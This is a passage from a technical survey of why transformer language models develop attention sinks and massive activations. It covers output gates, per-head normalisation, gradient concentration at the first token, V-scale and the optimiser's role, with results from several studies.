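| Nothing (a learned constant per head) | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
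| Position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Only a gate that depends on the hidden state and can differ between heads removes most sinks. The paper infers that a sink works as an implicit gate, which the model stops using when it has an explicit one. Gates controlled by a constant or by position halve the largest activation while lowering the sink ratio only slightly, which again partly separates massive activations from sinks.

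Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, confirm that the gate reduces both massive activations and attention to the first token. In a pair of one-billion-parameter Qwen models released by Qiu and colleagues, the largest activation was 17,536 without the gate and 378 with it. They also trained two versions of Pythia 410M on 15 billion tokens, narrowing the feed-forward blocks of the gated version to offset the gate's extra parameters. The largest activation, averaged for each layer, peaked at 643 in the ordinary version and 157 in the gated one, while average attention to the first token fell from 8.4 to 1.3 per cent with the gate. Across 56 training checkpoints, large activations grew steadily in the ordinary model but never rose sharply in the gated one.

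Even so, the gate doesn't remove every preference for particular tokens. Kim and colleagues trained further models with an end-of-sequence token between documents, then placed that token at chosen positions. When placed halfway through the text, the token was the strongest sink in 91 per cent of cases without the gate and 89 per cent with it. It received much less attention with the gate (5.5 per cent, against 19.9 per cent without), but still far more than an even share in a text of several hundred tokens.

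To remove the sink, a gate must also learn to take low values. In the one-million-parameter models of Rizwan and colleagues, adding a gate cut the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention to the first token went from 31.6 to 26.1 per cent, but this change is well within the noise, since three runs of the ungated model gave 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 per cent. After their short training, the average gate value was 0.69. Qiu and colleagues tested a gate that could not fall below 0.5. Its average value was similar, at 0.65, and it also left the sink nearly intact.

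### Normalising each head's output

Li and colleagues tried to remove the difference between the first token and later ones at an earlier point. Their head-wise RMSNorm rescales each head's output before the output matrix combines the heads:

ô = λ ⊙ o / RMS(o)

All heads share the learned vector λ. Models with 152 million parameters were trained on 20 billion tokens, four with this change and four without. With the change, the ratio of the first token's largest entry to its average entry, averaged over layers, fell from 82.7 (standard deviation 8.1) to 33.7 (standard deviation 2.7). Attention to the first token also fell, and the validation loss improved from 2.78 to 2.74.

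This ratio is a better measure for the question of cause than the absolute size of the largest activation, because it survives normalisation. A ratio of 34 is still high, but the spike no longer dominates as strongly. If all the other entries of a 4,096-channel vector were equal, a ratio of 83 would give the spike about 63 per cent of the squared length, and a ratio of 34 would give it about 22 per cent. (The small models have fewer channels, so their shares are larger.)

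Li and colleagues explain the result with their variance account, in which the normalisation restores the variance that averaging removes. But the change also makes sinks less useful. A head can no longer contribute almost nothing by attending to a short value vector, because the normalisation rescales even a tiny output to normal length. The shared λ can't reduce one head's output alone. This would explain why sinks weaken here but not under sandwich normalisation, which rescales the combined output of all heads and still lets one head contribute much less than another.

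They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which doesn't force attention weights to add up to one. Massive activations and attention sinks both weakened, but the model learned more slowly than the softmax baseline.

### Gates and sink terms in released models

Some developers now build such substitutes into full-scale models. According to Kim and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the gate on the attention output. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has it in all 24 of its global attention layers, as Rizwan and colleagues describe it, while the other 69 layers use a form of linear attention. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B uses the learned sink logit mentioned earlier. If b is this logit for a given head, token i gives token j the weight

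A(i,j) = e^(s(i,j)) / (e^b + e^(s(i,1)) + … + e^(s(i,i)))

where s(i,j) is the ordinary logit. The weights on real tokens can then add up to much less than one, so the head no longer needs a token to absorb the rest.

One reason to adopt a gate is that it lets a model train well at a higher learning rate. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 7.4 to 9.2. It stayed at 7.3 with the gate and was 7.4 with sandwich normalisation. Both methods keep large values out of the hidden state. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these values make training less stable by causing rounding errors at low numerical precision.

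### From altered designs to standard models

The DynamicTanh run shows that training can produce sinks without the usual massive activations, but it doesn't show that massive activations play no role in a standard model. The mechanism a model learns depends on its architecture. With RMSNorm, a few dominant channels give the first token a stable key, and once a model has learned to form sinks this way, training puts little pressure on it to learn another. DynamicTanh prevents this mechanism, and the model learns a different one during training. A trained Llama model can't switch mechanisms while it is running, so its sinks may still depend entirely on massive activations.

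The experiments on trained models fit this distinction. Removing the early feed-forward write in Llama 3 8B eliminated its sinks, while GPT-2 kept about half of its attention to the first position when all feed-forward blocks were off. How much sinks depend on large values seems to vary between trained models, and an average over redesigned models cannot show this variation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations and attention sinks appear together in ordinary models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. This could be because sinks normally use the large values, or merely because pre-norm training tends to produce both.

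Some redesigns also perform a function that massive activations may have served. If the token-mixing theory of *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* is right, the fact that large values disappear from a gated model is evidence that they had a function, which the gate now performs. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) makes the stronger claim that rescaling driven by outliers is essential for training transformers. The gated models train at least as well with much smaller outliers, so this claim can hold only if a gate counts as another way to rescale.

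*Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the conference version, says in its abstract that pre-norm "enables" the two phenomena to occur together. This wording fits the training runs well because it leaves open how much a trained pre-norm model depends on the connection between them.

Editing the redesigned models in the same way as the standard ones could show whether massive activations and attention sinks are really separate in them. In the sandwich model, an experimenter could remove the first token's largest channels while holding its value vectors fixed. If the sinks vanished, the model would still be using the same chain as standard models, only with smaller activations. If the same edit left the DynamicTanh model's sinks intact, that model would have a separate mechanism, which researchers could then look for in standard models.

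## Why training produces the large values

A spike of about 100 can dominate a normalised vector, yet trained models produce values in the thousands. Blocks use only the direction of a hidden state, so the proposal that large values cause sinks does little to explain why training keeps enlarging the spike. Chen and colleagues argue that sinks cause the large values, and they look for an explanation in the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how each weight should change.

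### How a sink collects gradients

For each batch of text, training computes how much a small change in any number in the network would change the prediction error, or loss. For a vector, these sensitivities form its gradient. In one attention head, the output for token t is

oₜ = A(t,1) v₁ + A(t,2) v₂ + … + A(t,t) vₜ

If the value vector of token s changes by a small amount δ, this output changes by A(t,s) δ. With gₜ as the gradient at oₜ, the loss changes by A(t,s) gₜ·δ. Adding up the contributions of all tokens that can attend to s gives the gradient of its value vector:

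∇(vₛ) = Σₜ A(t,s) gₜ,  t ≥ s

Attention weights therefore scale both the values in the forward pass and the gradients in the backward pass. If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half of their attention, their gradients reach it with a total weight of 500, compared with an average of about 0.5 for an ordinary token in the same text. The formula doesn't contain the sink's value vector vₛ, so the gradient can be large even when vₛ is close to zero.

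The collected gradients can also cancel one another. Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues deals with this by splitting each gₜ into a mean μ, which all tokens share, and noise εₜ. The noise has an expected squared length of at most σ², and the expected dot product of the noise at two tokens is at most ρ in magnitude. If M is the sum of the weights A(t,s) and S is the sum of their squares, then for given attention weights

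M²‖μ‖² ≤ E‖∇(vₛ)‖² ≤ M²‖μ‖² + σ²S + ρ(M² − S)

In the example, M is 500 and √S is about 16, so the head multiplies the shared part of the gradients by 500 but independent noise by only about 16. If the gradients share nothing (μ = 0), the lower bound is zero, so the theorem shows how a sink can concentrate gradients but doesn't prove that it always does.

The gradient at the first token's normalised attention input is usually much larger than at the tokens that follow. Chen and colleagues compared it with the average over the next 31 tokens and found a median ratio typically between 10 and 100, both in models they trained themselves and in released models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They call this concentration a gradient sink. It comes mostly from the value vectors and to a lesser extent from the keys. The first token's query gradient is exactly zero because that token can attend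 only to itself.

### How a large hidden state damps them

On its way to earlier layers, this gradient passes back through RMSNorm. Doubling a hidden state x leaves its normalised copy unchanged, and a small sideways change turns a vector of twice the length by only half as much. The gradient at x is therefore half as large too. Theorem 2 states this as a bound, where rms(x) is the root-mean-square size of x, γ is the largest gain in absolute value and g is the gradient at the normalised copy:

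‖∇(x)‖ ≤ γ‖g‖ / rms(x)

A larger spike damps the gradient more, even after the spike dominates the hidden state's direction. Suppose the ordinary entries of a 4,096-channel hidden state have a root-mean-square size of 0.3. A single spike of 100 then makes up 96 per cent of the squared length but damps the gradient only about fivefold. The two largest values in the Llama 2 7B example, 2,622 and 1,547, together damp it about 160-fold. A single early write has this effect in every block until the step-down.

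Chen and colleagues also traced gradients back through the blocks and found that the attention computation enormously amplified those at the first token. RMSNorm then shrank them roughly in inverse proportion to the norm of the hidden state, with a slope of about −1 on logarithmic axes. The total gradient in the residual stream barely changed across an attention block. In feed-forward blocks, the first token's gradients stood out much less before normalisation, so the pressure towards large values seems to come from attention.

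The slope is weak evidence for the account, because it follows from the formula for RMSNorm and would appear no matter what made the hidden state large. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tested the same relation in a 51-million-parameter model by deleting one large channel at a time. The product of the gradient and the root-mean-square size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. But deleting even the largest channel changed the root-mean-square size by only about 5 per cent, so the test can hardly distinguish inverse proportion from no relation.

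Showing that large values are useful also does not show how models learn them, because training reduces the loss and does not directly reward small gradients. In an earlier version of their paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that it explains why large values can be useful once gradient sinks exist, but not the whole process by which models learn them.

Gradients passing through RMSNorm may be one reason training produces the large values. Scaling the input x doesn't change the normalised copy, so the gradient that returns through RMSNorm is perpendicular to x. A step δ in a perpendicular direction always lengthens x, to √(‖x‖² + ‖δ‖²). Strong gradients could therefore lengthen the first token's hidden state until RMSNorm's damping of the gradient slowed its growth. This is only a conjecture, because training changes the weights that produce x rather than x itself.

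### Damping the gradient another way

If large values develop in response to gradient pressure, relieving the pressure in some other way should shrink them and leave the sinks in place. Chen and colleagues tested this with a change they call V-scale, which rescales each value vector before the head averages them:

v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

C starts at the typical squared length of a value vector, and each head adjusts it during training. At that starting value, V-scale halves a vector of typical length and multiplies its gradient by a factor between 0.5 and 1, depending on the gradient's direction. A sink's value vector might be a fifth as long, in which case it keeps 4 per cent of its length and between 4 and 11 per cent of its gradient. V-scale doesn't change the formula for attention scores.

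They trained Llama-style models with 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters, with and without V-scale, on 10 to 26 billion tokens. With V-scale, the first token's hidden state and feed-forward outputs became much smaller, but attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers. The first token's gradient still stood out, though less than without V-scale, partly because V-scale does not change the key path.

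A low-precision test shows the practical difference. The inputs to the matrix multiplications were stored as 8-bit integers, with one fixed scale for all tokens. If the largest input is 2,500, each step is about 20, and inputs smaller than about 10 in magnitude round to zero. The table gives perplexity and the success rate at finding a fact planted in a 2,048-token text.

| Model with 1 billion parameters | Normal precision | 8-bit, fixed scale |
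|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.8 / 98.0% | 33.6 / 1.5% |
| V-scale | 22.8 / 97.8% | 25.5 / 79.4% |

Storing only the inputs to the down matrices this way had nearly the same effect. This fits the earlier finding that extreme neuron values appear just before the down matrix writes the spike.

V-scale has a weakness as a test, because it also shortens the sink's value vector in the forward pass. According to the token-mixing theory, massive activations serve to shorten that vector, so the theory also predicts smaller spikes under V-scale. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a 0.3-billion-parameter control that changes the gradients but not the forward pass. The spikes still shrank and the sinks remained.

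This answers most of the objection. But if a spike helps keep the sink's value vector short, the model learns this partly from the same value gradients that the control weakens. The spikes could then be smaller because the training signal to build them is weaker, rather than because they are less needed. Checking whether the sink's value vectors stayed short in the control would help separate the two explanations.

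The gate on the attention output provides another test of the gradient account, because it also scales down the gradient that returns through each head. Kim and colleagues found that the gate shrank the massive activations and made value gradients less concentrated at the first token. This supports the gradient account but doesn't rule out other explanations, because the gate has other effects on the head.

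### A toy model in which sinks form

Two years earlier, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, used an artificial task to study how sinks form. Each sequence starts with a BOS token, followed by characters from a 64-character vocabulary. Normally the next character depends only on the current one. After any of three "trigger" characters, the model must instead repeat the character before the trigger.

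A one-layer model learns to use its attention head only for copying. At a trigger, the head attends to the previous character. Everywhere else it attends to BOS, whose value vector becomes very small, so the head adds almost nothing.

Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified version of this model. If the BOS value vector is small and constant, a larger BOS logit α reduces interference from the other tokens, but with diminishing returns. For large α, its growth follows

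dα/dt ∝ e^(−2α), which gives α ≈ ½ log t

A large α in turn makes training shrink the BOS value vector, because the head adds that vector to nearly every prediction. Sinks and small value vectors therefore reinforce each other. But the theory doesn't make a strong sink inevitable, because the loss has equally good minima at every value of α, as long as the value vector matches it. The trained models nevertheless ended up with large values of α.

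The theory also doesn't cover large hidden states, which appeared only in experiments with at least three layers. In those experiments, the length of the BOS hidden state grew linearly during training. When Guo and colleagues removed the first layer's output from one of the trained models, the BOS hidden state shrank to an ordinary length and the sink in the next layer disappeared. This matches the forward chain in a small model, but, as in similar experiments, the edit removes everything the layer writes, not only the large values.

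In further experiments, models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam, the optimiser used for most language models, still developed attention sinks but not the large hidden states. Models with ReLU attention, which doesn't force the attention weights to add up to one, developed neither.

### The part played by Adam

SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam instead divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Under Adam, a weight with a steady gradient of 0.0001 moves about as far per step as one with a steady gradient of 0.1, so a small but persistent gradient can make a weight very large.

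Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, traced outlier channels to these running averages. Their alternative, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients into another coordinate system before computing the averages, so that no channel of the hidden state is special. This effectively eliminated the outliers. *S2D* (2026) concludes from this and similar results that the extreme sizes are preventable by-products of the optimiser that the model does not need.

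Removing outlier channels doesn't necessarily remove the long hidden state, so that conclusion goes too far. A vector of length 3,000 spread evenly over 4,096 channels has entries of about 47, which are not massive. Such a vector would damp gradients just as strongly and could still give each head a fixed key. OrthoAdam shows why the length collects in a few channels, but the toy experiment with SGD suggests that Adam can also affect the length itself.

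*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* later examined the optimiser's role more precisely in Pythia 410M. It compared the push that enlarges the weights writing to the large channels with the weight decay that shrinks them. The push from the raw gradients was about 0.0001, far below the decay rate of 0.01, but it exceeded the decay rate after a normalisation like Adam's. Weights that write to randomly chosen channels got almost no push.

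Results in the same paper show that weight decay limits the growth, despite the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth" in its subtitle. In its 51-million-parameter model, the peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the decay rate, so quadrupling the decay rate roughly halves the peak. This would follow if the push on an activation of size m weakens as c/m while decay pulls it back with strength λm, since the two balance at m = √(c/λ). The c/m form was fitted to the data rather than predicted. Without decay, the activation never peaked during the run. The very large spike that Shangwen Sun and colleagues saw in their own run without decay therefore supports this account.

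The bound in Theorem 2 can't provide such a limit, because it gives only the minimum size a hidden state needs to damp a gradient sufficiently and doesn't penalize larger hidden states.

Which channels spike depends largely on chance. Three Pythia 410M models that differed only in their random seed shared none of their top three channels.

Adam alone isn't enough to produce large values. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports much smaller activations in models that use Adam and ordinary normalisation but whose architecture provides the rescaling they need. The V-scale models also used AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay.

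| Training set-up | Sinks | Large first-token state |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, softmax, Adam | yes | yes |
| Toy model, softmax, SGD | yes | no |
| Toy model, ReLU attention, Adam | no | no |
| Llama-style model, AdamW | yes | yes |
| Llama-style model with V-scale, AdamW | yes | much smaller |

In these experiments, the large values appear only with both a sink and an optimiser like Adam, while the sinks can form without the large values. It is uncertain how far this applies to full-size models, because the SGD result comes from a toy task. The survey by Su and colleagues describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that trained on a trillion tokens without extreme outliers. Switching to the Muon optimiser was not enough to prevent them, and the model also needed two other changes.

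*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tests a different explanation, that spikes arise because one residual stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer. Vemula gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected stream for the answer, and the first-token spike formed again in that stream. Vemula takes this as a sign that spikes have a function. The result counts against the shared-stream explanation, but it would also occur if the optimiser produced spikes wherever it could, even if they had no function.

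### Which appears first

If sinks cause the large values during training, sinks should begin to form first. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median through the training of nine Pythia models. Massive activations were absent at the start. In the middle layers the ratio rose roughly logarithmically until the end of training, while in the first and last few layers it peaked early and then declined. A formula with five parameters fitted these curves closely (mean R² of 0.984). But the study didn't measure attention, so it can't show whether sinks or massive activations formed first.

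Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured massive activations and attention sinks in Pythia 410M and 6.9B and found that they emerged together at around step 1,000. The public checkpoints can't show which came first, because there are none between steps 512 and 1,000.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked only the sinks, in three models with about one billion active parameters each. In OLMo 1B, heads that continue repeated patterns had formed by 23 billion training tokens, and the share of heads that strongly favoured the first token jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between 117 and 264 billion. This order fits the toy model, where attention to BOS started to rise as the head learned to copy. In all three models, sinks appeared first in the middle layers and never in the first two. Xu calls this an architectural property, but it can't hold for every transformer, since Llama 3.1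 8B has sinks in its first layer when the text starts with BOS.

OLMo 7B shows the clearest difference in timing between the sinks and the large values. In one of its later layers, Guo and colleagues found that attention to the sink tokens rose quickly and then stayed between 90 and 100 per cent. The norm of the first token's hidden state kept growing linearly throughout training, so most of its growth came after the sinks were already strong. That fits the gradient account, but it would also happen if a modest spike had produced the sinks and Adam had then kept enlarging the spike.

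### Compatibility with the forward chain

The gradient account is compatible with the forward chain because gradients act only during training. They therefore can't explain why removing an early feed-forward write from a trained Llama 3 8B makes its sinks disappear. The forward chain can explain this, but not why the values reach the thousands.

The two processes could also reinforce each other. A weak sink can form without any spike, for example because heads detect the BOS embedding. The gradients that accumulate at the sink could then increase the norm of the first token's hidden state, which would make its key more stable and strengthen the sink. No experiment has yet tracked this loop step by step.

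The models that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained only on long-context predictions fit the gradient account badly, because they had few sinks but some of the largest activations. If sinks drive the growth of large activations, fewer sinks should have meant smaller activations. These models aren't yet a clear counterexample, though, because tokens late in the text may still attend heavily to the first token, and the training signal starts from those late tokens.
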